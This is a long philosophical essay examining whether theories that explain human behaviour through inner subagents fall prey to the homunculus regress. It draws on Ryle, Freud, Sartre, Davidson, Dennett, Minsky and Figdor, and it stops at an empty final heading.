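# The homunculus problem for models of minds made of subagents

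## What is the homunculus problem, and what is a mind made of subagents?

The homunculus problem is an objection to theories that explain what a person does by positing agents inside the person. In philosophy and psychology, a *homunculus* (Latin for "little man") is an inner agent posited to explain some ability of the whole person, such as seeing or choosing, and assumed to have that same ability. Critics reply that this leaves the ability as unexplained as before. The objection bears on theories in which a mind consists of subagents, which are agents with their own goals that compete, vote or bargain over what the person does.

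Suppose a woman sits down at nine to write a report due at noon. She opens a news site, follows a link, and is still browsing at half past ten, though she knows she should be writing. We can describe her as a single agent with conflicting desires. She wants to finish the report, but at each moment her desire to read something new is stronger. We can also describe her as two agents in dispute. One is focused on the deadline and keeps trying to get her back to the document, while the other cares only about the next interesting page and keeps winning.

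Kaj Sotala, who wrote a long series on multiagent models of mind, describes a similar habit in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*. A bored person looks at their phone and finds something interesting on social media, and the reward strengthens the habit. As a deliberate simplification, Sotala treats the habit as one subagent, which responds to boredom by producing an intention to look at the phone, and sets a goal-directed subagent against it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes on neuroscience, explains weakness of will differently in *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*. His example is a person who wants to get out of bed but can't leave the pillow. The appeal of thoughts about getting up makes getting up more likely, and the appeal of thoughts about the soft pillow makes it less likely. For Byrnes, that is the full explanation, and it involves no inner decider. So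 the woman's morning can be described with one agent, two, or none, and these descriptions disagree about what is going on inside her head.

### The inner viewer and the inner thinker

The best-known homunculus comes from the theory of vision. Light enters the eye and forms an image on the retina. Suppose someone completes the explanation of sight by saying that something in the brain looks at this image, as a person looks at a film. This explanation assumes the ability to see, which it was supposed to explain. If the inner viewer sees by means of an image inside itself, then that image needs a viewer too, and so on without end.

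Hardly anyone would defend the theory in this simple form, but people still assume it without noticing. In the checker-shadow illusion, two squares of a drawn chessboard are the same shade of grey, but the one in a drawn shadow looks much lighter. A common explanation is that the brain corrects for the shadow and shows us the corrected picture, which implies a viewer inside the head who looks at it. People make a similar mistake when they say that nobody really sees a glass, only the light that reaches the eye. The optic nerve carries a compressed version of what the retina receives, and the visual cortex processes it further. Anyone who says that observing happens at one of these stages is assuming an inner observer who receives the result.

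Describing one part of the brain as "looking" at another does not always create this problem. Francis Crick and Christof Koch, in a passage that *The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* quotes, suggest imagining that the front of the brain looks at the sensory systems, most of which are at the back, and they deny that this leads to an infinite regress. They are right as long as the front does a different job, such as selecting a movement, because the regress would return if the front had to see the way a person does.

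In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle used an argument of this kind against what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that an act is intelligent because the agent first considers a suitable rule or plan and then applies it. Considering a rule is itself something that people do well or badly. A chess player can think of the wrong maxim, or of the right maxim in the wrong position. If every intelligent act needs an intelligent act of considering before it, then that act of considering needs another before it, and so on, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle concluded that people do some things intelligently without first considering a rule or plan. He could still accept that people often plan before they act, but not that prior planning is what makes action intelligent in every case.

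Psychologists have run into the same problem. Edward Tolman explained how rats find food in a maze by crediting them with expectations and a "cognitive map". Edwin Guthrie objected that if a thought must come before each action, something must also cause the thought. Much the same argument applies to choice. If an inner judge weighs writing against browsing and chooses browsing, the judge is doing just what the woman was supposed to be doing.

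### When a regress does harm

An infinite regress needs a principle that repeats and something to start it. The principle has the form "X has the property F because X stands in some relation to Y, and Y also has F." Once anything has F, the series never stops.

Some series of this kind are harmless. If it is true that snow is white, then it is true that it is true that snow is white, and so on forever, but the truth of the first statement does not depend on the later ones. Other series conflict with known facts. The idea that every chicken hatched from an egg laid by an earlier chicken is logically consistent, but the Earth once had no chickens. An endless nest of viewers fails for a similar reason, because the space inside a skull is limited.

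The failure that matters most for theories of mind is assuming the property they set out to explain, which has little to do with infinity. Suppose a neighbour has a bag of sugar because a friend gave it to her, and the friend got it from a cousin. Each step correctly explains how one person got the sugar, but no number of steps explains how anyone got any. Philosophers distinguish between a local explanation, of why a particular thing has a property, and a global one, of why anything has it.

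"She went on browsing because the browsing subagent was stronger than the writing subagent" may be a good local explanation. It gives a reason why she browsed instead of writing, and with some detail about the two subagents it could predict what would have got her back to work. But it fails as a global explanation of how anything weighs options and chooses if the subagents weigh options and choose in the same way she does. In that case, it already fails at the first inner agent, whether or not the theorist posits a second one inside it. Whether a theory of subagents has a homunculus problem therefore depends on what the theorist uses it to explain.

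### Who experiences, and who decides

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, uses the phrase "homunculus problem" for a difficulty about experience. Demski agrees that the little viewer is a terrible picture of the brain, but finds that people cannot seem to do without it when they talk about illusions. They say that they know two squares match, but their brain insists that the squares differ. A simple model of the brain as a calculator of probabilities can assign confidence to the squares matching, to their differing, or partly to each. It cannot represent a person who is sure that they match and still sees them as different. In Demski's usage, a theory can have the homunculus problem even if it contains no little man, because it leaves out the one who has the experience.

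The dispute over subagents is about who or what makes decisions. In *The Active Self*, Byrnes examines the intuition that each person contains a "decider of decisions", the source of everything they do on purpose. He called this decider the homunculus until January 2026, when he dropped the name, partly because the philosopher he had borrowed it from, Daniel Dennett, had mostly described a passive spectator. Byrnes holds that the decider is a concept the brain learns as it models itself, and that nothing in the brain's workings corresponds to it.

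Byrnes's evidence also suggests that experiencing and deciding are separate things. Some people, after long practice of meditation, report that they are aware of events but have lost any sense of a self that causes them. Byrnes notes that many of them still write books and compete for academic jobs. These self-reports are more direct evidence of how people picture themselves than of how brains select actions, but they make it risky to assume that explaining the experiencer would also explain the decider.

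### Two senses of "agent"

If a subagent is a component that is itself an agent, then what counts as a subagent depends on what "agent" means. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* notes that the word has no commonly accepted formal definition. Roughly, an agent is a system that has goals and some model of its surroundings, and uses them to choose actions. *Agent*, a research group's outline of the subject, gives a fuller list: a boundary between the system and its environment, channels for input and output, a model of the world, a representation of values, and a mechanism, such as planning or search, that uses the model and the values to pick actions.

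In the weak sense, anything counts as an agent if some part of it fills each of these roles, however crudely, so even a thermostat qualifies. The temperature set on the dial serves as its values, the thermometer reading as its model of the world, and the comparison that switches the heating on or off as its search. This definition is broad, but others also use the term broadly. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* fits thermostats and human beings into one scheme, in which the thermostat simply has fewer actions available. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence sorts agents into five classes, and the lowest, the simple reflex agent, only matches what it senses to a rule of the form "if this, do that". Dubberly Design Office's *Intelligent Agents and Multi Agent Systems* (2024) reproduces this classification.

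Many people will fairly object that a thermostat does not search for anything, because it has only two options and a fixed rule for choosing between them. In the strong sense of the word "agent", an agent plans flexibly from its own view of the world. It can work out what would follow from an action it has never tried, and if one route to its goal is blocked, it looks for another.

Suppose the woman in the browsing case installs a program that blocks news sites. If her browsing comes from a subagent in the weak sense, meaning a reaction that boredom triggers, the reaction will now lead only to a blank page and may fade. A browsing subagent in the strong sense would look for a way around the program. If it could tell the evening before that she meant to install the program, it might try to stop her.

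People are sometimes this cunning in acting on an impulse. Byrnes imagines someone trying to give up smoking who, without stopping to reflect, empties a parent's bag, takes the cigarette from the bottom and puts everything back. This takes a plan of several steps, which could have been made by a smoking subagent or by the whole person, driven by one desire.

In the weak sense, the claim that the mind contains subagents is close to trivial. Every mammal has mechanisms that keep its temperature and blood sugar near a target, each with something that measures and something that responds. A house with a heater and an air conditioner on separate thermostats also contains subagents in this sense, and the two will work against each other if the thermostats are set badly. The strong sense is a bolder claim that a person has several planners, each with its own picture of the world. The obvious alternative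 is that a person has one capacity for planning, which serves different goals in turn. Sotala's short definition of the term allows either reading. It describes subagents as independently acting components with varying goals and beliefs, but says one may also think of them as more passive, for instance as sets of beliefs that a single system consults one at a time.

People can easily slide from the weak claim to the strong one. Sotala draws on a model of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions. Different brain systems send the basal ganglia "bids" for or against an action, and a strong bid leads to rival systems being inhibited until one action dominates. If a predator bursts into a restaurant, a diner's threat system outbids the hunger system and the diner runs. The model gives some support to the idea that action has many competing sources, though Sotala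 grants that neuroscientists only partly understand the process. The word "bid" suggests bidders who judge how much to offer, but the mechanism doesn't need them. It also doesn't amount to internal bargaining, because one system can suppress another without anticipating how the other will react. In bargaining, components with different goals settle what the whole does by agreement or exchange, each responding to what the others would do.

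### Coherence, prediction and mechanism

People mostly act in a fairly unified way, and a theory of subagents has to account for that. Coherence is the degree to which a system's choices fit one consistent set of goals and beliefs. Sotala offers a rough test: a coherent agent that becomes aware of a better strategy for reaching its goals will switch to it. Someone who learns that doing the chores in another order would save time usually changes the order. The woman at her desk fails the test because she knows the better strategy but doesn't switch to it.

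Coherent members do not guarantee a coherent group. Imagine that three subagents decide by majority vote whether she writes, browses or sleeps:

| Subagent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | write | browse | sleep |
| B | browse | sleep | write |
| C | sleep | write | browse |

A and C prefer writing to browsing, A and B prefer browsing to sleeping, and B and C prefer sleeping to writing. Each subagent's ranking is consistent, but the group's majority preferences form a cycle.

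Sotala explains *akrasia*, or acting against one's better judgement, as disagreement among subagents. Some subagents think a change of habit would be an improvement, others remain unconvinced, and the system as a whole decides to carry on as before. On this view, much apparent incoherence disappears, because the person as a whole never judged the new habit to be better. But if a theorist can add a subagent for every puzzling act and give it whatever weight the act requires, the account can explain anything a person might do and will therefore predict very little.

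How literally to take talk of subagents depends on what kind of description it is. Dennett called predicting a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and goals the *intentional stance*. The stance works for cats, countries, and a thermostat that "wants" the room at twenty degrees. Sotala's *Sequence introduction* similarly describes agents as things we can usefully model as having beliefs and goals, and it calls agency a "leaky abstraction". Programmers use this term for a simplification that hides a system's details until they cause something the simplification did not predict.

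A mechanistic description names a system's real components, what each of them does, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. In an old thermostat, a strip of two metals bends as the room cools and closes an electrical circuit. A description of what the thermostat wants can also be accurate, but its success is poor evidence about the mechanism. Diplomats predict a country's moves by asking what it wants, without concluding that the country has a brain. Similarly, "part of her wants to keep browsing" may predict the woman's morning just as well and reveal as little about her neurons. Internal bargaining would be a mechanistic description of her only if she had components that hold different goals and adjust to one another.

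Theories that put agents inside a person vary considerably in how much agency those inner agents need. Sigmund Freud posited a censor that keeps forbidden wishes out of consciousness. Marvin Minsky's society of mind builds intelligence out of agents that are not themselves intelligent. The psychiatrist George Ainslie treats willpower as a bargain between a person and their future selves. John Wentworth, in *Why Subagents?*, starts from theorems according to which a system either maximises a single scale of value or wastes resources, and uses subagents to model systems that leave some pairs of options unranked. Internal Family Systems, a psychotherapy that Sotala reconstructs in *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, has clients negotiate with "parts" of themselves. According to Scott Alexander in *What Is Going On In IFS?*, the client is supposed to find out whether a part accepts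 the deal, not decide it. Other writers hold that coherent behaviour can come from components that are not agents. At the other extreme, Richard Ngo's coalitional agency treats every intelligent agent, human or not, as a coalition of smaller agents.

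## Does explaining a person by inner agents explain anything?

The homunculus problem is easier to assess as a numbered argument:

1. Some behaviour, B, needs explaining because it takes a certain ability, A.
2. The theorist explains B by positing an inner agent that has A.
3. Positing something that already has an ability does not explain that ability.
4. So A remains unexplained.

The argument is valid, but critics often conclude more from it than it supports. Its conclusion is only that the theory doesn't explain an ability in general. The theory may still be a good explanation of what one particular person did.

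The first premise is true of some questions about people and false of others. If we ask how anyone can compare a report with a news site and pick one, we are asking about an ability. But people puzzled by the woman who browses all morning usually want to know why she browses when she thinks she should be writing, which is a question about a conflict.

The third premise is hard to deny, but the second is false if the inner agents can do less than the person can. Dennett replies to the whole argument by making the agents simpler and simpler until none needs intelligence. The self-help writer PJ Eby complains that the "parts" of Internal Family Systems aren't simplified in this way.

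Critics who raise the homunculus problem may mean that a theory leads to an infinite regress, is circular, or posits more agents than it needs. A theory can have any one of these faults without the others.

Ryle could derive a regress because his opponents held a general rule about all intelligent acts. A theorist who says that people use an inner censor to hide shameful wishes from themselves has no such rule, and need not give the censor a censor of its own. Still, fear of the regress influenced the early psychology of attention, as Lockie (2003) describes in *Depth psychology and self-deception*. People at a party cannot fully process every conversation they hear, so they have to select the most important one, but to know which one that is they would have to process them all. An inner selector who understood every conversation would have the ability that the listener lacks. Psychologists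 therefore allowed the selector to react only to crude signals, such as a loud bang or the listener's own name.

The charge of circularity is about evidence. Simon Boag, a psychologist who has written at length on repression, objects that theorists infer Freud's censor solely from the censoring they use it to explain. Molière mocked this kind of reasoning through a doctor who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Independent evidence would answer the charge. If damage to one small region of the brain stopped people from forgetting shameful things but left the rest of their memory intact, neurologists would have grounds beyond the censoring itself for believing in a censor. The numbered argument would still apply if they couldn't explain how that region recognises shameful things.

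*Addressing mental plurality* (Boag, 2011) examines theories that put several knowers inside one person. Boag thinks that mental conflict justifies such theories and that the homunculus objection fails. But he takes seriously the worry that theorists divide the mind needlessly, ad hoc and as often as they like. He requires anyone who posits a knower to describe the knower itself, not only what it knows. A theorist who met this demand could not add a new subagent each time a person did something odd.

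### Freud's censor and Sartre's reply

Self-deception looks impossible if we model it on deceiving someone else. In Lockie's example of Jones deceiving Smith, Jones knows something, has an interest in Smith not believing it, and acts to prevent that belief. If Jones and Smith are the same man, he must both believe and not believe the same thing. Lockie, following the philosopher Alfred Mele, calls this the static paradox. The man must also carry out a plan to mislead himself while knowing what he is trying to hide, which is the dynamic paradox.

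Freud divided the person into opposing powers. In lectures that Spade (1996) translates for a course on Sartre, Freud describes a dream as the outcome of a fight between a power that wants to express something and another, the "dream-censor", that tries to prevent it. Usually they compromise, and the wish enters the dream in a form that the dreamer cannot recognise. In Freud's papers of 1915, according to the online psychoanalytic encyclopedia No Subject, censorship opposes the return of repressed material on its way through an "antechamber" to the "drawing-room" of consciousness. Freud found signs of the same struggle in his patients, whose associations would stop or wander when the conversation approached a painful topic. He called this resistance.

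Jean-Paul Sartre, in *Being and Nothingness* (1943), asked which part of the patient resists the analyst. He ruled out the conscious ego, because the patient has chosen to be treated and, on Freud's theory, knows no more about the meaning of his own reactions than the analyst does. He also ruled out the repressed wish, because it is trying to become conscious, which is what the analyst wants too. That leaves the censor, since only it can tell that the analyst's questions are getting close to what it is hiding. (Spade notes that Sartre uses "censor" more broadly than Freud, who mostly kept the word for dreams and otherwise spoke of repression.) The censor also lets through hunger, thirst and permissible sexual desires, and to be this selective it must know what it represses. Sartre added that all knowing includes awareness of knowing. The censor must therefore be aware of the forbidden wish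 in order not to be aware of it, and this is the self-deception that Freud brought in the censor to explain.

In the numbered argument, B is the patient's evasion and A is the ability to know something while hiding it from oneself. Does the censor really have that ability?

Lockie's example of Joe supports Sartre's step from selecting to knowing, which may seem weak because a spam filter selects without knowing anything. Joe has sex with men in secret and thinks of himself as straight. He dwells on his wedding and on the fellow soldiers who think him macho, and whenever a memory of sex with a man comes up, his attention moves quickly away. Whatever directs his attention has to recognise all kinds of memories as evidence about his sexuality, which a selector that reacted only to loud noises and names could not do. Lockie is defending Freud, but agrees with Sartre that some part of the mind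 must interpret what it hides.

Sartre's next step is much weaker. Few psychologists would now accept that all knowing includes awareness of knowing, since people follow grammar rules they cannot state. More importantly, the censor does not have to be the one who is deceived. In another of Lockie's sketches, one part of a man desires men, another holds the standards of the society he grew up in, and a third keeps the desire hidden from the part that would condemn it. This third part can know everything and deceive other parts without paradox, just as Jones deceived Smith.

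So Freud's defender can escape both paradoxes, but only by positing a part of the mind that understands memories, foresees trouble and keeps secrets. Lockie does not explain how it does any of this. He thinks Jerry Fodor and Dennett overturned the homuncular objection long ago. But they defended inner agents that are simpler than the person, and a part clever enough to interpret a man's sexual memories is not obviously simpler than the man.

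Sartre also asked how a repressed wish could disguise itself unless it knew that it was forbidden and had a plan for getting past the censor, which would make the wish a second cunning agent. He thought that some cases did not fit Freud's theory at all. The Viennese psychiatrist Wilhelm Stekel had described women who denied feeling any pleasure in sex, though their husbands reported signs of it, and who admitted to thinking about the household accounts during it. Sartre took them to be distracting themselves from a pleasure they knew about. The husbands were hardly impartial witnesses, so their reports are poor evidence that the women felt any. But people do distract themselves in this way, and they don't need a censor to do it.

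### Repression without a liar

Freud often described repression in ways that do not require an all-knowing inner agent. In the passages Spade translates, Freud calls it an effort to run away. The ego suspects that satisfying some instinct would be dangerous but is too weak to master the instinct, so it retreats as it would from an external danger. Freud also warned against imagining the ego and the id (his name for the instinctual side of the mind) as two camps, since the ego is only the organised part of the id. Boag adds that Freud explicitly rejected the idea of several knowers in one person and proposed that a single consciousness turns alternately to different groups of ideas.

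If this was Freud's considered view, Sartre attacked a picture Freud used rather than the theory he held. But without a second knower the old puzzle returns, because the ego has to notice that a wish is dangerous before it can avoid it. Boag, in *Psychoanalysis, self-deception, and the problem of teleology*, calls this the problem of "knowing in order not to know".

The philosopher Sebastian Gardner also rejects the view of the unconscious as a "second mind". He sees it as a source of inherently irrational desires, which seek expression through wish-fulfilment and phantasy (the psychoanalysts' spelling for unconscious imagining). Such desires need no plan, so a thirsty sleeper may dream of drinking without any part of the sleeper choosing the dream to deal with the thirst. This is a good answer to Sartre's question about how wishes get into dreams, but it is less helpful in explaining why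 the patient falls silent just as the analyst gets close.

Learned inhibition could explain that silence. Suppose a boy's parents shame him whenever he shows anger at his father. Angry thoughts come to frighten him, the fear interrupts them, and the relief that follows strengthens the interruption. After enough repetitions, the first hint of anger turns his mind elsewhere. Nobody inside him examines the thought and forbids it. Freud's comparison of repression to flight fits this account well. Morag (2023) makes a similar proposal in *Sartre's bad faith, the Freudian unconscious, and a case of #METOO*, calling the censor that Sartre criticised a homunculus and proposing an unconscious made up of "associative patterns of inattention".

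The two accounts predict different things in the consulting room. A learned inhibition should be clumsy, interrupting harmless thoughts that resembled the frightening one and missing a painful topic if the analyst approached it in unfamiliar words. A censor that understood the analyst's questions would make neither mistake. Experiments in which people try not to think about something mostly count against the idea that we can lose unwelcome knowledge by deliberately ignoring it. They are weaker evidence against learned inhibition, which is not deliberate.

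### Davidson's boundaries

In *Problems of Rationality*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (2004) defended dividing the mind with arguments that rely little on clinical evidence. His essay "Paradoxes of Irrationality", first published in 1982, starts from how we ordinarily explain actions. A man walking in a park trips on a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home, he thinks the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, returns to the park, and puts the branch back where he found it. (Davidson took the story from one of Freud's case histories.) Everything the man does after tripping makes sense given what he wanted and believed. For Davidson, these wants and beliefs explain his actions only if they also caused them.

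Now suppose the man goes back even though he judges that, all things considered, it is not worth the trouble. His worry about the branch is still a reason for going, but it doesn't explain why he fails to act on his overall judgement, since he holds, like most people, that one should. Davidson answers that the worry affects him twice. It is first weighed against other considerations and is outweighed. Then it causes him to ignore his principle of doing what he judges best. It is not a reason for ignoring the principle, because wanting to move a branch is no argument against doing what one judges best.

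This leaves Davidson with a dilemma. If we describe the worry merely as a force, like a blow to the head, what happens to the man is not irrational. If we describe it as a mental state that explains what he does, we expect it to be a reason, and it isn't one. Davidson resolved this by considering two people. A gardener who wants a neighbour to visit grows a beautiful flower, and the neighbour comes in to see it. The gardener's wish caused the visit, but it was not the neighbour's reason for visiting, and the neighbour may never have known about it. So one mental state can cause another without being a reason for it, if the two states are separate enough. Davidson concluded that if this happens within one person, there must be a boundary in that person's mind.

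Self-deception seems to need a boundary too. In another of Davidson's examples, Carlos has failed his driving test twice and his instructor is discouraging. The thought of failing again is painful, so he dwells on his charm and on the fact that he knows the examiner until he believes he will pass. He remains aware that the evidence points to failure, which is why he has to keep trying to convince himself otherwise. Davidson thinks a person can believe he will pass and also believe he will not, but nobody can believe the contradiction that he will both pass and not pass. So something must stop Carlos from combining his two beliefs. According to Davidson, Carlos has temporarily walled off his usual rule of believing what the evidence as a whole supports.

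These divisions are much weaker than the ones Sartre attacked. They do not separate reason from passion, because a person who weighs a passion against a reason must have both on the same side of the boundary. They can be temporary, and the person can be conscious of what is on either side. The divided parts also overlap, since Carlos's two beliefs contradict each other only because both draw on the same knowledge of driving tests. Davidson denied that a division requires "a little agent" inside it, and in a later essay he described a single mind that is not wholly integrated.

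Davidson requires a part of the mind to be more consistent than the whole. *Composite Subjectivity and Psychological Conflict* goes further on similar grounds, counting a set of mental states as a subject in its own right if it is more unified than the whole person. Jekyll and Hyde, for example, are two subjects within one man. But consistency is a modest requirement. Carlos's hopeful beliefs may fit together very well without any capacity of their own to plan, so they need not be a subagent in the strong sense.

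The numbered argument does not apply to Davidson's divisions, because there is nobody inside them, but the charge of circularity does. Davidson posits a boundary between any obviously conflicting beliefs. He says that introspection does not discover such boundaries, and calls them conceptual aids to describing irrationality coherently. If our only evidence for a boundary in Carlos is that his two beliefs stay apart, we cannot use the boundary to explain why they stay apart. Davidson more or less conceded this when he wrote that he had never intended a psychologically revealing explanation of self-deception, and had wanted only to make it seem less inconceivable.

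Davidson may not have needed boundaries even for that. *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* quotes and rejects an objection from the philosopher John Heil. Heil's example is a man who insults someone against his better judgement. The man ranks his desire to insult low among his reasons, but the desire is stronger than its ranking suggests, so he acts on it. Davidson could reply that this explains why the man insults someone but not why a principle he sincerely holds has no effect on him. But if a desire can be stronger than a judgement, it can presumably be stronger than a principle too.

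### Wishes that work like tropisms

Mark Johnston (1988), in *Self-Deception and the Nature of Mind*, explained self-deception by what he called a mental tropism. Botanists use "tropism" for movements such as a plant's growth towards light, which benefits the plant without any planning. Similarly, an anxious wish for something to be true tends to produce the belief that it is, and the belief relieves the anxiety. The tendency may benefit the person, but no inner agent uses it for that purpose.

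On this account, Carlos is afraid of failing and wishes he would pass. The wish leads him to believe that he will, and he feels better. No part of him sets out to mislead another, so we do not have to ask what the misleading part gained or how it learned to lie.

Davidson would answer that a wish can cause a belief without supporting it only if a boundary in the mind separates the two. But one of his own examples makes this hard to maintain. Humming a tune can make a person remember a name, though the tune is not a reason for remembering it. Davidson calls this simple association and does not think it irrational. It would be strange to place the tune and the name in different divisions of the mind. If one mental state can prompt another in this way without a boundary, so can a wish prompt a belief.

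Lockie's general objection to accounts without inner parts is that they either explain only mistakes that nobody had a motive for making, or bring back a part that understands what it is hiding. Johnston's tropism seems to avoid both outcomes, because it starts from a wish and needs no interpreter. Joe is a harder case than Carlos, because he keeps two lives apart and his attention turns away from very varied memories. Some of his cunning may be aimed at his wife and his friends in the army, which would be ordinary lying and require no planner besides Joe himself. But that would not explain his selective attention. Lockie accepts that simpler accounts are adequate for some cases of self-deception, and leaves it to further research to determine how many need a more complex one.

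Dividing a person can still be useful. Suppose Carlos tells his friends that he will pass, but puts off paying the deposit on a car that he will need only if he does. If he had a single settled belief, either his talk or his caution would be hard to understand. If he has two beliefs that guide different activities and that he seldom considers together, we can expect both. We can also predict that he will be uncomfortable when a friend asks about the deposit, because the question makes him consider both beliefs at once. The division explains the conflict, as long as we can find out which belief guides which activity without simply inferring it from what he does. It does not explain how Carlos judges evidence, recognises an awkward question or decides to hold on to his money, and putting an agent on each side of the division would not explain these abilities either.

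## Does the regress stop if the inner agents are simpler?

An inner agent with all of a person's abilities explains none of them, but one that does only part of the person's job might explain something. The psychologist Fred Attneave argued this in "In Defense of Homunculi" (1961). As quoted in Nizami's *Reductionism ad absurdum* (2017), Attneave says that a regress begins only "if we try to make the homunculus do everything". If the eye and the visual cortex pick out edges and shapes before anything reaches the inner agent, that agent has less to do than the person. A theorist can put another agent inside it that does even less, and the series will eventually end.

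Daniel Dennett developed the idea in *Brainstorms* (1978), in a passage that *Competition in the brain* (Dennett, 2008) reprints. He based it on how a programmer might get a computer to understand questions in English. The programmer first divides the job among agents such as evaluators, rememberers and overseers, specifying what each must achieve but not how. The programmer then divides each of these into less clever agents. Eventually the only agents left just pick the larger of two numbers when told to, which a machine can do.

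The philosopher William Lycan defended the same strategy under the name *homuncular functionalism*. In his version, the members of the team are "more specialized and less talented" than the person they make up. According to Figdor's *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, the doctrine requires that the parts have different abilities from the whole, that these abilities be simpler, and that the theorist go on dividing until no part does anything intelligent.

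### From a question to a switch

A program could answer the question "Which is higher, Ben Nevis or Snowdon?" using four components. The first matches the sentence to the pattern "Which is higher, A or B?" and extracts the two names. The second looks the names up in a table and returns 1,345 and 1,085 metres. The third picks the larger number, and the fourth prints the name that goes with it. None of the four could answer the question alone, and the third would work equally well on the prices of two sofas.

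We can divide this number-picker further. The computer stores the heights in binary, Ben Nevis's as 10101000001 and Snowdon's as 10000111101. When two binary numbers have the same length, the larger is the one with a 1 in the first place from the left where their digits differ. Here the first two digits match, and the third is 1 for Ben Nevis and 0 for Snowdon. So the number-picker needs only a component that steps along the digits and another that compares one pair at a time.

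A few switches that know nothing about mountains can compare a pair. Two switches sit in a row on a wire. The first closes when Ben Nevis has a 1, and the second closes when Snowdon has a 0. Current flows only if both are closed, which means that Ben Nevis has won. A second wire with the conditions reversed detects a win for Snowdon.

Here, a component is simpler if it doesn't need the ability being explained, whatever its size. The table of heights could be enormous and still qualify, but a tiny component that had to understand the question would be no progress. In the first division, no component needs the ability to answer questions. In the second, neither component of the number-picker needs to be able to tell which of two numbers is larger. In the last, the components' behaviour follows from how switches work. At each stage, what the components lack has to come from their arrangement,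 so a bare list of them would explain very little.

A programmer could easily cheat by drawing a box labelled "work out what the question means" and stopping there. Dennett admitted that drawing a box in a flow chart amounts to putting a little man in it, and he accepted that the little man would have to be explained later. The mountain program leaves no little man unexplained because it handles only one form of words. It fails if asked "Is Snowdon the taller of the two?" Dennett had no complete chart of how a person understands English, so his 1978 reply showed how the regress could end, but not that it does.

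He also addressed who looks at the final result. He argued that the more the early stages have interpreted a signal, the less sophisticated the later ones need to be. Nizami finds this backwards, since physiologists expect processing to become more sophisticated on the way from the eye into the brain. But processing can grow more sophisticated overall while the last component does very little. When the number-picker receives the two heights, the difficult work is already done, and it only has to compare the digits.

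### Minsky's mindless agents

In the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky set out to build a mind from many small parts he called agents, each "mindless by itself". One of his examples is a child stacking blocks. An agent called Builder turns on Add, which turns on Find, Get and Put to locate a block, pick it up and place it on the tower. Get relies on Grasp and Move. Builder seems to know how to make towers when we consider it together with everything it turns on, but by itself it only turns other agents on and off.

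*Examining the Society of Mind* compares one of these agents in size to a typical component of a computer program. Such a component is not an agent in the strong sense. Grasp, for example, has no picture of the world and cannot look for another way to get a block when its usual movement fails. Some of Minsky's agents are not agents even in the weak sense, because a part that turns on three others in a fixed order lacks even a crude model of its surroundings. *The Society of Mind* therefore does not support the view that a person contains several planners, although both use the word "agent".

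Minsky (2005) does describe larger units in *The Self*, a draft chapter for a later book, where a woman called Joan has several "sub-personalities". Her Business Self prefers the profitable option, her Social Self prefers whatever would please her friends, and her decision depends partly on which of them is active. Some of them may try to take over. These sound like subagents in the strong sense, but Minsky adds that they share most of Joan's skills and common-sense knowledge. He also compares a marked change of mood to a different program starting to run. His description would fit one planner whose goals change with the situation about as well as it fits several planners.

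### Dividing the job and dividing the person

Dennett's programmer divides an ability into tasks. Someone who explains a wasted morning by a writing subagent and a browsing subagent divides a person by her goals, and this does not discharge the homunculus. If the component that looks up heights had sole control, it could not answer a question about mountains. But a browsing subagent in the strong sense, with sole control of the woman at her desk, could still read, compare links and find a way around a program that blocks news sites. It has all her relevant abilities and lacks only some of her goals, so there are now two planners to explain instead of one.

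The theorist could avoid a regress by further dividing each planner into tasks. But then only the division into tasks would explain planning, and it would explain a single planner equally well.

Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, argues that intelligent inner agents could explain some behavior. If surgeons opened a man's head and found intelligent little men connecting his senses to his muscles, the discovery would explain how the man avoids walking into walls and keeps up a witty conversation. The hypothesis is outrageously false, but it is not empty, since an empty explanation could not be false. The explanation would be only local, however, and Sober thinks that inner agents have to be stupid because psychologists also want to know what seeing is.

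Dennett himself sometimes blurred the difference between tasks and goals. In the Big Think interview *When Daniel Dennett Changes His Mind*, he describes breaking a whole person down into "sub-agencies" that have their own agendas. His favourite image, a committee, has the same drawback, because the members of a real committee are whole people with goals of their own. Some computer models of behaviour avoid the image by having no controller, whether single or divided.

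### Parts that do what the whole does

Figdor denies that the parts have to be simpler. Scientists often explain what a whole does by pointing to parts that do the same thing. A machine lifts boxes partly because a camshaft in its engine lifts valves, and a piano string vibrates partly because its molecules do. Figdor also says that planets rotate partly because the nuclei of their atoms rotate, but this is a poor example, since the spins of the nuclei mostly cancel out. If a part can lift or vibrate, it is not obvious why a part could not remember or decide.

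Her main evidence is that psychologists have models of mental abilities precise enough to test on anything. In 1978 Roger Ratcliff proposed the drift-diffusion model for choices between two options, such as whether a blurred picture shows a face or a house. Evidence builds up as a running total, which starts at zero. If the picture shows a face, the total rises at an average rate *v*, with random noise of strength *s* pushing it up or down. The person answers "face" if the total reaches a limit *a*, and "house" if it reaches −*a*. In the simplest version of the model:

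- the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−2va/s²));
- the average time to decide is (a/v) × tanh(va/s²).

With *v* and *s* both equal to 1, raising the limit from 1 to 2 raises accuracy from 88 to 98 per cent and makes the decision take about two and a half times as long. People likewise slow down and make fewer mistakes when they try to be accurate. Researchers have since applied the model to fruit flies, and it took experiments to find out whether it fit them. Figdor argues that if it also fits a part of a brain, we have the same kind of reason to say that the part decides. We would then not need to posit a series of ever stupider inner agents, because we can use the equations to tell when a system has an ability and ordinary research into mechanisms to find out how.

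Figdor is right that no rule of logic forbids using the same word for a part and for the whole. But the drift-diffusion model explains a choice with one component that adds and another that checks the sum against a limit, and both are very like the adders at the bottom of Dennett's hierarchy. Deciding in this sense is so simple that a few neurons might do it without anyone suspecting a homunculus. Showing that some part of the woman plans a morning's browsing would take a much richer model. Figdor also grants that an explanation is incomplete until someone has shown how the parts at each level do what they do, which is what critics who raise the homunculus problem are asking for.

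### Can the last step succeed?

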